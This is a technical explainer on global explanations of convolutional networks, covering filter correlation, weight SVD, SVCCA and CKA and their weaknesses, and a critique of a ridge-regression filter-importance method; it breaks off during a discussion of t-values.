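# Feature correlation and filter importance in convolutional networks: what global summaries show about how a network decides

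## What a convolutional filter is and what a global explanation claims

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model for data laid out on a grid, most often images. It is a stack of layers, most of which consist of filters, which are small arrays of numbers called weights. Each filter slides across the layer's input and produces a strong output wherever the input matches a particular pattern. Researchers used these networks to recognise handwritten characters in the 1990s. They became the standard tool of computer vision after 2012, when one of them won the ImageNet challenge, a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, by a wide margin.

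Filters learn their patterns during training, which starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at a time to reduce the network's errors on labelled examples. The finished network may have tens of thousands of filters, with no description of what each one detects, so researchers look for summaries of how it reaches its answers. Two common summaries are feature correlation and filter importance. Feature correlation is the degree to which the outputs of two filters (or two layers) rise and fall together over a dataset. Filter importance is a score for how much a filter matters to the predictions. Both aim at a global explanation, which is a statement about how the network behaves over a whole dataset or class rather than on one image.

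### A small convolution, worked through

For example, a 6×6-pixel grey-scale patch, where 0 is black and 10 is bright, might contain a bright vertical stripe two pixels wide. The filter is a 3×3 array that responds to vertical edges.

```
patch                   filter         output
0  0  0 10 10  0        -1  0  1        0  30  30 -30
0  0  0 10 10  0        -1  0  1        0  30  30 -30
0  0  0 10 10  0        -1  0  1        0  30  30 -30
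0  0  0 10 10  0                        0  30  30 -30
0  0  0 10 10  0
0  0  0 10 10  0
```

The filter starts over the top left corner, where each of its nine weights is multiplied by the pixel underneath and the products are added. Every pixel there is 0, so the sum is 0. One step to the right, the filter's right-hand column lies on the stripe. Each of the three rows contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 10) = 10, so the sum is 30. At the far right, the bright pixels are under the −1s and the sum is −30. So this filter gives a large positive value where the image goes from dark to bright, a large negative value where it goes from bright to dark, and 0 where the brightness is uniform.

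The output is smaller than the patch because a filter three pixels wide has only four positions across six pixels. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, give the general rule that an input of width i and a filter of width k yield an output of width (i − k) + 1. Padding the border with zeros makes the output larger, and moving the filter in bigger steps makes it smaller. Signal-processing texts call the operation above cross-correlation, since a true convolution flips the filter first, but Dumoulin and Visin note that the distinction doesn't matter when the weights are learned. Cross-correlation in this sense is unrelated to feature correlation.

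### From feature maps to a class

The 4×4 output is the filter's feature map for this patch, which many papers call a channel. A filter and its feature map together form a unit, which some papers call a neuron. A layer runs many filters over the same input and stacks their feature maps, and the next layer's filters run over the whole stack. A filter whose input has m maps therefore consists of m small arrays, one for each map. Each array runs over its own map, and the filter's output is the sum of the m results.

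A convolutional network can have thousands of filters. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) described ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that later work on explanation often uses. It has 22,720 filters, not counting those on its shortcut branches. The first layer has 64 of them, each with 147 weights (7×7 for each of the photograph's red, green and blue channels).

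Between a convolution and the step after it, many networks rescale each feature map. This is batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, it replaces each value x in a map by

y = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that map's values, over all locations and over a small batch of training images. The numbers γ and β are learned, one pair for each feature map. After training, μ and σ are frozen at their values for the training data as a whole, so the step becomes a fixed linear rescaling. Suppose the edge filter's values average 6 over the training data with a standard deviation of 12, and that γ and β are both 1. The row 0, 30, 30, −30 becomes 0.5, 3, 3, −2.

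The network then applies a non-linear function, because a stack of convolutions alone would be equivalent to a single linear operation. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(x, 0), keeping positive values and setting negative ones to zero. The row becomes 0.5, 3, 3, 0. This removes the response to the bright-to-dark edge, so detecting that edge requires another filter, such as one with the signs reversed.

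Pooling shrinks the map by summarising small windows of it. Taking the maximum of each 2×2 window leaves 3 and 3 in each row, while taking the average leaves 1.75 and 1.5. Either way, the result depends less on the edge's exact position. Averaging over the entire map gives 1.625, a single number for this filter on this image. "Activation" can mean one value in a feature map or this spatial average, and studies of whole datasets often use the average.

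ResNet-50 also has residual connections, which add a block's input x to the result of its layers, F(x), so that the block's output is y = F(x) + x. He and colleagues introduced them because very deep networks were hard to train. On ImageNet, their plain 34-layer network had a higher error rate than their plain 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%), while the 34-layer network with residual connections had an error rate of 25.03%. Residual connections add channel by channel, so a channel holds a running total of contributions from one filter in each of several successive blocks. This makes it harder to treat a channel as the output of one filter.

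At the end of ResNet-50 the network averages each of its last 2,048 feature maps to one number a_k. A final layer turns these into a score for each class c,

s_c = b_c + Σ_k w_ck · a_k

and a function called softmax converts the 1,000 scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. In this last step a filter's contribution to a class score is simply the product w_ck · a_k. Filters further back have no such figure, since they affect the score only through everything that comes after them.

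### The order of the filters is arbitrary

This arithmetic does not depend on the order of the filters. If we swap filters 5 and 9 in some layer, along with their normalisation constants, and also swap the parts of the next layer's filters that apply to maps 5 and 9, the network computes exactly the same function, because every sum in the next layer has the same terms in a different order. The second swap is essential. *Find the Lady* (2023) works through a toy network in which exchanging two neurons alone is likely to change the output, and permuting the next layer's weights to match restores it.

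*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) writes the reordering for a fully connected layer as a permutation matrix P. The layer's weights W and biases b become PW and Pb, and the next layer's weights V become VPᵀ. ReLU acts on each value separately, so reordering before or after it gives the same result, and Pᵀ then undoes P. Convolutional layers work the same way, with whole filters in place of single neurons. This freedom covers only the order of the filters. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) notes that rearranging the positions inside a filter does change the network. For example, shuffling the nine weights of the edge filter stops it from detecting edges.

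A single layer of 64 filters has about 10^89 equivalent orderings. Ainsworth and colleagues put the total at 10^35160 for VGG16, an older network without residual connections, and at 10^55109 for ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 figure looks like an overcount, because multiplying out the layers as if each could be reordered freely gives almost exactly that number. Residual connections force some layers to share an ordering, and allowing for this lowers the exponent to about 25,600, which still leaves an enormous number of orderings. The ordering a training run ends in depends only on its random seed, so filter 5 in one trained network has no special relation to filter 5 in another, and anyone comparing two networks filter by filter has to match the filters first.

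Within one network, a channel's index does carry over from step to step. Batch normalisation keeps a separate pair γ, β for each map, and pooling works on each map separately, so channel 12 is still channel 12 after both. Residual connections also link indices across blocks. In *Permute, Quantize, and Fine-tune*, Martinez, Shewakramani and colleagues (2020) reordered weights to make networks easier to compress, and found that ResNet-50 layers whose outputs are added together must share one permutation. Channel 12 after one block is therefore linked to channel 12 after the next, even though the number 12 was originally arbitrary. Some designs restrict the order further. Depthwise convolutions, in which each filter takes only one input map, leave a network with few free permutations, and group normalisation, a relative of batch normalisation, uses the index to decide which channels to normalise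 together.

The scale of a filter's activations is also arbitrary. In a ReLU network without normalisation, one can double a filter's incoming weights and bias, halve the weights that the next layer applies to its map, and leave the network's output unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes this symmetry alongside permutation. The rescaling doubles the filter's activations without changing its importance, so a large activation is poor evidence of importance, at least until one has looked at the next layer's weights.

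### Local and global explanations

Suppose a network labels a photograph "zebra". A local explanation covers only that photograph, usually with a heatmap. In a network like ResNet-50, we can make one from the final layer with little computation. We multiply each of the last feature maps for the image by its weight for the zebra class, add the results, and stretch the sum over the photograph. The heatmap's average over all locations equals the zebra score apart from the constant b_c, so the heatmap shows how much each location contributes to the score. A bright area over the animal's flank marks a region that raised the score, but it doesn't show whether the flank would raise the score in another photograph of a zebra.

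*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a global explanation of a network as a simple model that approximates it well over all the inputs the network is meant for. It defines a local explanation as a simple model that needs to fit only within some distance of one input. Under these definitions, a global explanation can fail by being too complicated or by fitting badly, and we can check for both.

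A ranking of filters or a table of correlations is a looser kind of explanation, since nobody can run it on an image in place of the network. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, observes that global methods commonly take on the easier goal of understanding a complex model only at the level of its modules. Filter summaries likewise describe parts of the network, and explaining how the network uses those parts to classify takes a further argument.

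Any summary of this sort also discards information. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that simple models standing in for a network can hardly capture all its irregularities, so what they imply about a single case may be wrong. Averages can also mislead about single cases. A filter might raise the zebra score by 2 on photographs taken in grassland and lower it by 2 on photographs taken in zoos. If the dataset holds equal numbers of each, the filter's average effect is zero, the same as that of a filter with no effect. In *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) complained that most global methods reduce a network's decisions to a single set of features. They proposed reporting several sets, each with the proportion of samples it explains best.

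### Three questions about a filter

Discussions of what a filter "does" often conflate three questions that require different measurements. To find what the filter responds to, researchers collect the images that activate it most strongly, or synthesise such an image. To find what its activation varies with, they record activations over a dataset and correlate them with those of other filters or with the class scores. To find what changes without the filter, they need an intervention called ablation, which means replacing the filter's activation with zero, its mean or some other fixed value and running the network again.

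These answers can differ. Suppose a layer contains two identical copies of the edge filter, and the next layer gives the second copy a weight of zero throughout. The second copy responds to the same edges as the first, correlates perfectly with it, and correlates just as strongly with every class score. Yet deleting the second copy doesn't change the network's output on any image.

A filter's map might hold the value 0.5 everywhere on every image. The filter responds to nothing in particular and its output never varies, but the next layer may use that 0.5 as a constant offset. Setting the map to zero could then change every prediction, while setting it to its mean, which is also 0.5, would change none. The answer to "what changes without it?" therefore also depends on what replaces the filter's output. Filters in trained networks are rarely this simple, and experiments are needed to find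 how much the three answers differ in practice.

Researchers disagree about which of these questions a global explanation has to answer. Some measure which filters vary together and which vary with the output, and treat the resulting pattern as a description of how the network classifies. Others hold that a filter matters only if removing it changes the predictions, and base their importance scores on that. A third group takes a more laborious approach, assigning meanings such as "edge" or "eye" to individual filters and tracing the weights that connect them until they can recognise a computation. Still others doubt that the filter is the right thing to study. If a network stores more features than it has filters, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, then the meaningful components are directions, which are weighted combinations of many filters' activations. A score for any one filter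 would then mix several directions.

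## Measuring how filters and layers vary together

Correlation takes the least work of these approaches and is a sensible place to start with an unfamiliar network. It works on unlabeled images. Nobody has to guess beforehand what the filters detect, so the results include filters that respond to patterns without a name. One pass over the images covers every pair of filters, whereas removing one pair at a time to see what changes would take 2,016 passes for a layer of 64 filters. The resulting table shows which filters duplicate each other, which form groups and which resemble no others.

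### Correlating filters within a layer

The usual measure is the Pearson correlation. For two filters with activations a and b, it is

r = Σ (a − ā)(b − b̄) / √( Σ (a − ā)² · Σ (b − b̄)² )

where ā and b̄ are the averages and the sums run over all the recorded values. The result is 1 if the two sets of values rise together in an exact straight line, −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises, and 0 if they have no linear relation. Doubling a filter's activations doesn't change r, which is useful because the scale of a filter's activations in a ReLU network is arbitrary.

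The sums can run over images, using one spatial average per image, or over every position in every image. This choice can completely change the answer. In the toy example below, filter A responds to dark-to-bright edges, filter B responds to bright-to-dark edges, and filter C is a copy of A with doubled activations. One image is blank, one has a single bright stripe, and one has two. Each feature map has four positions.

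```
            image 1    image 2    image 3    averages
filter A    0 0 0 0    4 0 0 0    4 0 4 0    0  1  2
filter B    0 0 0 0    0 4 0 0    0 4 0 4    0  1  2
filter C    0 0 0 0    8 0 0 0    8 0 8 0    0  2  4

r over image averages      r over positions
     A    B    C                A      B      C
A    1    1    1           A    1    -0.33    1
B    1    1    1           B  -0.33    1    -0.33
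C    1    1    1           C    1    -0.33    1
```

All three filters look identical when their responses are averaged over each image, because every stripe has one edge of each kind, but only A and C look identical when compared position by position. A and B both average 1 over the 12 positions. At the six positions where one of them is 4 and the other is 0, the product of their deviations is 3 × (−1) = −3, for a total of −18. The six positions where both are 0 contribute +6. Each filter's squared deviations add up to 36, so the correlation between A and B is r = −12/36 ≈ −0.33.

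Comparing image averages can therefore find filters that respond to the same photographs, but comparing values at individual positions is better for finding duplicate filters. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) used values from random positions in random images from the ImageNet validation set. With either method, the correlations depend on the images as well as the network. For example, a filter for stripes and a filter for grass will correlate strongly in a dataset whose only striped objects are zebras on grassland.

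### Comparing weights instead of activations

Two filters with similar weights should do similar things, and comparing weights requires no images. *The SVD of Convolutional Weights* (Praggastis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) flattens each filter of a layer into one row of a matrix W. Multiplying W by its transpose gives a matrix whose entry (i, j) is the dot product of filters i and j. Dividing each entry by the product of the two filters' lengths gives their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 like a correlation.

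This table can disagree with the table of activation correlations. Before the bias and the ReLU, a filter's output at one position is the dot product of its weights w with the patch of input underneath. Over many patches, the covariance of two filters' outputs is therefore

cov(i, j) = w_iᵀ Σ w_j

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the values in a patch. This is proportional to the dot product of the weights only if those values all have the same variance and don't correlate with each other. Neighbouring pixels in photographs correlate strongly.

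The cosine similarity between two filters' weights doesn't determine the correlation between their outputs, so a table of one can't replace a table of the other. Suppose two pixels have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. A filter with weights (1, 0) copies the left pixel and a filter with weights (0, 1) copies the right one, so their cosine similarity is 0 but their outputs correlate at 0.9. Filters with weights (8, −5) and (5, −8) have a cosine similarity of 0.90, but their outputs correlate at about −0.01. Both mostly compute the difference between the pixels, which varies little because neighbouring pixels are so alike. Overall brightness varies much more, and it raises one filter's output while lowering the other's, which cancels the effect of the shared difference.

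Praggastis and colleagues go on to apply the singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of splitting a matrix into simpler parts:

W = U S Vᵀ

The columns of V are patterns the size of one input patch, perpendicular to one another. The diagonal of S holds the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies each pattern, and U describes how each amplified pattern is spread over the filters. The example network for handwritten digits has 32 filters of 3×3 weights in its first layer, so W has 32 rows and 9 columns and there are at most nine patterns. Before the bias and the ReLU, all 32 feature maps are mixtures of nine underlying maps, so they can't all be uncorrelated with each other, whatever the images.

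A convolution can also be written as a much larger matrix that gives every filter a separate row for each position. For the second convolutional layer of VGG16, this matrix has about 3.2 million singular values, while the smaller one has 64. To choose between them, Praggastis and colleagues took a statistic that earlier work had linked to test accuracy and calculated it for each matrix. Across three families of ImageNet networks, the statistic predicted accuracy better when calculated from the smaller matrix.

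They then sorted the patterns by class. A pattern counts as significant for a class if its average signal exceeds a high threshold on, for example, 75% of the images in that class. In the second layer of the digit network, ten patterns were significant for at least one digit. They fell into four groups, one of which was significant for every digit. This gives a hierarchy from general patterns to specific ones. Praggastis and colleagues infer that the patterns with the largest singular values are the features most important to the network. However, a large singular value means only that the layer would amplify the pattern if it occurred. The pattern might be rare in real images, or the next layer might give it little weight. Their evidence consists of example and synthesised images, and they did not test what happens when a pattern is removed.

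### Correlating filters with the output

The same formula can measure the correlation between a filter's activation and the network's output. In *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling*, Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (2017) used this correlation to choose the filters that explain a single prediction. They made 50 noisy copies of an image by multiplying each pixel by a random number close to 1, ran them through the network, and scored each filter by the absolute value of its correlation with the output. They then traced the activations of the top five filters in each layer back to patches of the image.

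The network was a VGG16 trained to tell pictures with people from pictures without. Over five test images, 93% of the patches chosen by correlation contained part of a person. Four simpler scores, based on the sums and variances of weights or activations, did about as well, at 91% to 94%. With the top 20 patches, the correlation score did slightly better than these four, at 85% against 79% to 82%. Another score, which favoured filters whose activations stayed steady under the noise, did best in both comparisons, with 96% in the first and 91% in the second.

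The evidence for the correlation score is weak, since it comes from only five images. Fifty copies is also a small sample for ranking hundreds of filters. About one in twenty unrelated filters will have a correlation above 0.28 in absolute value by chance, or about 25 in a layer of 512. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that the score selects filters with a large influence on the output, but they didn't test this by altering filters.

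We can make the score global by computing it over a whole dataset instead of the noisy copies. This changes what it measures, because the images now differ in content as well as noise. Any filter that responds to something commonly found near people will correlate with the "person" output, whether or not the network uses that filter. The score also treats each filter separately, so ten nearly identical filters all get the same high score, whereas a regression on all the filters at once would have to divide the credit among them.

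### Matching filters between two networks

If filters are natural components of a solution to a task, separately trained networks should learn similar ones. Li and colleagues tested this with four networks based on AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet challenge. They had the same design and training data but different random starting weights, and all classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the validation images correctly. To match the filters, Li and colleagues correlated every filter in a layer of the first network with every filter in the same layer of the second.

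Li and colleagues paired the filters in two ways. First, they matched each filter in one network with its most correlated partner in the other, even if another filter already had that partner. Then they allowed each partner only once and chose the pairing with the highest total correlation. For many filters, both methods gave the same partner. Where the partners differed, the one-to-one match often had a much weaker correlation. They suggest that one network might use six filters to cover a set of patterns, such as faces, while the other uses five, leaving the sixth without a counterpart.

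The share of filters with no partner correlating above 0.5 varied greatly by layer:

| Convolutional layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters with no match above 0.5 | 17% | 37% | 63% | 92% | 75% |

Li and colleagues repeated the matching with mutual information, which also detects non-linear relations, and seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same. The result therefore doesn't seem to depend on the choice of Pearson correlation.

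Li and colleagues next tried to predict each filter in one network from a weighted sum of filters in the other, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. Each prediction used an average of 4.7 filters in the first layer and 2.5 in the second, so many filters that have no single counterpart do correspond to a small group. In the third to fifth layers the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and they didn't know why. They suggest that networks learn common subspaces (sets of patterns that a group of filters can produce together) but divide them among individual filters differently. If so, a description of a single middle-layer filter applies largely to the training run that produced it.

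### Groups and co-activation graphs

A correlation table for hundreds of filters is too large to read, so researchers often turn it into a graph. Li and colleagues made each filter a node and joined two nodes if their correlation exceeded a threshold, such as 0.2. They then used spectral clustering, which divides a graph into groups with strong links within each group and weak links between groups. When they clustered filters from two networks together, one group contained four filters from one network and three from the other, all of which responded to green objects. Groups are easier to compare across networks than single filters because they needn't be the same size.

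Two visualisation tools extend this idea. Summit (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) draws a separate graph for each class. Its nodes are the channels most often among the strongest responders to images of that class. It joins channels in neighbouring layers when the earlier one contributes heavily to the later one's feature map, so its links depend on weights as well as activations. NeuroCartography (Park and colleagues, 2021) groups filters that respond most strongly to the same image regions. It also places filters that often respond strongly together near each other on a map, so a filter for dog faces may end up near one for dog tails.

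A co-activation graph, which counts strong responses, can link two filters whose Pearson correlation is close to zero. This can happen when the filters share their few strongest images but have little in common on the rest. Co-activation graphs and correlation graphs also both depend on a cut-off. Li and colleagues' threshold leaves out negative correlations, so two filters look unrelated even if one consistently responds weakly when the other responds strongly.

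### Comparing whole layers

If separate networks share subspaces rather than individual filters, comparing whole layers makes sense. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, represent each filter or neuron as a list of its activations over a dataset, and a layer as the subspace those lists span. Their method, singular vector canonical correlation analysis, first applies an SVD to each layer's activations and keeps enough directions to account for 99% of the variance. It then finds the pair of weighted combinations of these directions, one from each layer, that correlate best, then the next best pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations.

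To compare the same convolutional layer in two networks, Raghu and colleagues treat each channel as one list of values over all images and positions. Positions in different layers have no natural correspondence, so when comparing different layers they treat every position in every channel as a separate neuron.

Raghu and colleagues also tested whether the directions they found affected the network's accuracy. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, they kept only the top directions of a fully connected layer of 512 neurons. With 25 directions, the network was nearly as accurate as with the full layer. It was much less accurate when they kept the same number of individual neurons, chosen at random or by highest activation. This is stronger evidence than a correlation alone, because they changed the network and measured the result.

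The measure that later became standard is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, counts it among the most widely used. Let X be a table of activations with a row for each image and a column for each feature in one layer, and let Y be the same for another layer, both with the column averages subtracted. Linear CKA is

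CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Apart from a constant, the numerator adds up the squared covariances between every feature in one layer and every feature in the other. Kornblith and colleagues show that it also equals something quite different. If we make a table of how similar each pair of images is according to the first layer, and another according to the second, the numerator measures how well the two tables agree. The denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

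These measures differ mainly in which changes to a layer don't affect the score. In the table, "rotating" means replacing the filters' activations with mixtures of them that preserve all distances between images.

| Score unchanged by | Reordering filters | Rotating | Rescaling the whole layer | Rescaling one filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-match filter correlation | yes | no | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | yes | if the same directions are kept |
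| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no |

Kornblith and colleagues argue against similarity measures that ignore every invertible linear transformation, even though the next layer could undo any of them. They prove that such a measure gives the same score to all representations with at least as many independent features as there are images, and convolutional layers can easily have that many. They also argue that the relative sizes of directions carry information, because separately trained networks tend to agree on the large ones.

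To test the measures, they trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. For each layer in one copy, the most similar layer in another copy should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best version of SVCCA. CKA also helped find faults. In a network made eight times deeper, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, and classifiers trained on each layer confirmed that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through.

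The layer-matching test assumes that layers at the same depth perform the same function, which is plausible for networks with the same architecture. Its result is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that 92% of the filters in the fourth layer had no match, since rotation changes individual filters without changing CKA.

### Where CKA goes wrong

A high CKA score can hide large differences. Split each layer's activations into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions ordered by variance. Kornblith and colleagues' formula weights each pair of components by the product of their variances, so the small ones hardly count. If we delete some components and compare the layer with its former self, the score is

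√( sum of squared variances kept / sum of all squared variances )

If a layer has ten components of variance 10 and ninety of variance 0.5, deleting the ninety removes 31% of the total variance, but the CKA between the original and reduced layers is still 0.99.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found this with BERT, a language model. They deleted components of its last layer, smallest first, and had to remove 97% of them before the change in CKA exceeded the difference between two copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier reading that layer had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing would score 50%. CKA's formula doesn't depend on the type of network, so convolutional layers with a few dominant components will behave similarly. In the second-to-last layer of Kornblith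 and colleagues' networks, the shared part had only about ten dimensions out of 64.

Small changes spread over all the features also have little effect on CKA. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which applies CKA to language models, derives an upper bound on the drop in CKA that grows with the square of the change in the activations.

Scores are also too high when there are many features and few images, a bias that *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses. With enough features, each image in any layer is far more similar to itself than to the other images, so the two similarity tables agree along their diagonals. For two layers of unrelated random noise with p features each and n images, the expected score is roughly p/(p + n). With 2,048 features and 1,000 images, that is 0.67. Real activations usually have fewer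 effective dimensions, so the bias is smaller.

An unbiased version of CKA corrects this problem by leaving out the diagonals. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) calculates it in small batches so that the activations for a whole dataset needn't fit in memory. Using more images also helps. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between ImageNet models stabilised at about 10,000 images, while a variant that emphasises small distances between images needed 30,000.

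A low score is also an unreliable sign that two layers do different things. For example, one layer might have 64 uncorrelated filters with equal variance, and a second might be identical except that it has 64 copies of the first filter instead of one. If the next layer divides its weight for that filter among the copies, the network's output doesn't change. But linear CKA between the two layers is 0.25, and it approaches 0.125 as the number of copies grows. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that in suitable cases duplication alone can bring the score arbitrarily close to zero for networks that compute the same function.

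Other harmless changes have similar effects. Davari and colleagues (2023) showed that moving some images' activations far from the rest can greatly change CKA, even when a linear classifier can still separate the classes. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that strong noise in directions irrelevant to the task lowers the score between otherwise identical representations. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that stretching long distances more than short ones can lower CKA even though every image keeps the same nearest neighbours.

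Defenders of CKA reply that moderate distortions do little harm. *POUR* (2025), a paper on making networks forget learned information, proves that mildly stretching individual channels changes CKA only slightly, and names batch normalisation as a common cause of such stretching. The proof covers only mild stretching, however, and channels in a ReLU network can differ greatly in scale without any change in the network's output. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025), a study of brain activity, compared CKA with an older method that correlates tables of distances between images. The two agreed closely across brain regions (r = 0.91), although CKA gave more weight to dominant components. Because both measures are built on similar tables, they may share the same faults.

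Agreement with behaviour is a better test of a similarity measure. Ding and colleagues checked whether pairs of representations that a measure rates as far apart also differ in what they can do, such as how accurately a simple classifier performs on them. They tested language models and 100 small residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. Orthogonal Procrustes, an old method, performed most consistently. It rotates one layer's activations to lie as close as possible to the other's and measures the remaining distance. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, also includes a version that allows only reordering, so it compares individual filters.

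*Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* (2026) reports a related test that reset single layers, either to their weights from before training or to new random ones. Linear CKA distinguished the two kinds of reset, but it was less closely related to the network's test accuracy than two other measures, one based on disagreement between activations and one on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between probability distributions. No measure has passed every test of this kind. When Ding and colleagues tried to predict how networks would perform on data unlike their training data, they found one set of cases in which none of the measures did significantly better than chance.

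## Explaining a network by regressing its output on its filters

A regression on all of a layer's filters at once can divide the credit among similar filters, unlike separate correlations. *Hybrid CNN-Interpreter* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) builds a global explanation around such a regression. The University of Tasmania group released a preprint in 2022 and a conference version in 2023.

The method appeals to developers partly because one procedure describes both layers and filters. Each filter gets a score whose sign shows whether the filter is associated with a higher or lower prediction. The method needs only feature maps and predictions, so it can be applied to any convolutional network by layer, stage or residual block. Once the activations are saved to disk, the regression takes little computation.

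### The procedure

In the first, local half of their method, Yang and colleagues connect each layer directly to the network's final probability layer. This gives a separate prediction for each layer, so a developer can follow one image through the network and see where the prediction becomes right or wrong.

For the global half, they run the training images through the network and average each feature map to a single number. A layer of 64 filters then gives each image a row of 64 averages a_k. They predict the output y from these averages with a linear formula,

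ŷ = b + Σ_k β_k · a_k

and choose the coefficients β_k by ridge regression, which minimises

(average of (y − ŷ)² over the images) + λ · Σ_k β_k²

The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty on large coefficients, and λ sets its strength.

The ridge penalty suits filters because many of them correlate. Suppose two filters are identical and the output is twice the activation of either one. Coefficients of 2 and 0 fit perfectly, but so do 1 and 1, or 1,000 and −998, so ordinary regression has no unique solution. Of all the pairs that fit perfectly, 1 and 1 has the smallest sum of squares. Ridge regression penalizes that sum, so it gives both filters the same coefficient, just below 1.

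Yang and colleagues use the coefficients and their t-values as measures of filter importance. A t-value is a coefficient divided by its standard error, which estimates how much the coefficient would vary from one sample of images to another. To compare two layers, they correlate the coefficients from one with those from the other.

### The brain-scan experiment

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 253 brain scans, which they expanded to 2,065 images by adding altered copies. An AlexNet and a ResNet classified each image as showing a tumour or not.

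Predictions from single layers didn't improve steadily with depth. For one tumour image that the AlexNet got wrong, the second convolutional layer gave the best prediction, and for one that the ResNet got right, the second and third of its five stages gave better predictions than the others.

In the regressions, a few filter numbers kept the same sign through much of the network:

| Where | Mostly positive | Mostly negative |
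|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, all layers | 20, 31 | 28, 35 |
| ResNet, blocks of stage 4 (filters 256–288) | 263 | 259, 270, 284, 285 |

Filter 20 had a positive effect in nine AlexNet layers, mainly early and middle ones, while filter 37 was positive in deeper layers.

The coefficients of each AlexNet convolution correlated strongly with those of the batch normalisation after it. In the ResNet, the coefficients of stage 4 correlated negatively with those of stages 1 to 3. Yang and colleagues take this to mean that stage 4 has a negative effect, and they note that the ResNet's prediction for their example image also got worse from stage 4 on. Within stage 4, the blocks correlated positively with each other, though the correlation weakened with depth. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers could use such results to skip poor layers or eliminate filters.

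### A step that removes the signal

The printed algorithm contains a step that would defeat the regression. Before averaging a feature map, it standardises the map by subtracting the map's own mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then rescales the values around 64. If k is the multiplier used in rescaling, the steps are

z = (x − mean of the map) / (standard deviation of the map)

x′ = k · z + 64

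average of x′ = k · 0 + 64 = 64

The average is 64 for every filter on every image, because standardised values always average 0. For example, maps with the values 0, 0, 0, 4 and 0, 0, 0, 40 have averages of 1 and 10, but both standardise to −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73, so the weak and strong responses give the regression the same input.

The algorithm also clips extreme values, which can move an average away from 64. By then the map no longer holds any information about the strength of the response, so any differences that clipping creates depend only on the map's shape, such as whether it has a few sharp peaks.

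If every average were exactly 64, ridge regression would give every filter in a layer the same coefficient. The published coefficients vary in sign and size, so either the variation comes from the clipping or Yang and colleagues ran code that differs from the printed algorithm. The second explanation is quite plausible, because researchers often rescale feature maps this way for display, and Yang and colleagues could easily have included that step in the written description by mistake.

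The regression needs some standardisation because it penalises filters with small activations most, and the scale of a filter's activations can be arbitrary. Averaging each map first and then standardising each filter's averages across the images would fix this. The problems below remain even if the code did this.

### More filters than images

The last stage of a network like ResNet-50 has 2,048 feature maps, one per filter. If 18 of the 2,065 images are set aside for testing, fewer images than filters remain. The images also come from only 253 scans, so they contain much less independent information than 2,065 unrelated images would.

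With more filters than images, many different sets of coefficients give exactly the same predictions on the data, so the data can't determine which set is right. Bühlmann (2012) shows in *Statistical significance in high-dimensional linear models* that ridge regression in this case estimates only the projection of the true coefficients onto the space spanned by the rows of data, which is the part of them that the images can determine.

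The projection can reverse the ranking of two filters. Suppose filter A averages 1 and filter B averages 2 on the only image, and the true coefficients are 5 for A and 0 for B. The output is 5 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 5. Coefficients of 1 for A and 2 for B also give 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, but their squares add up to 5 instead of 25. Ridge regression with a very small penalty therefore gives coefficients close to 1 and 2. These fit the data almost perfectly but rank B above A, even though B has no effect on the output.

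A second, different image would be enough to determine the regression coefficients in this example. A layer of 2,048 filters needs at least 2,048 images that differ in enough ways, and many more if the filters are strongly correlated.

### What the t-values mean

In ordinary regression, the t-value of filter k is

t_k = β̂_k / ( s · √[(XᵀX)⁻¹]_kk )

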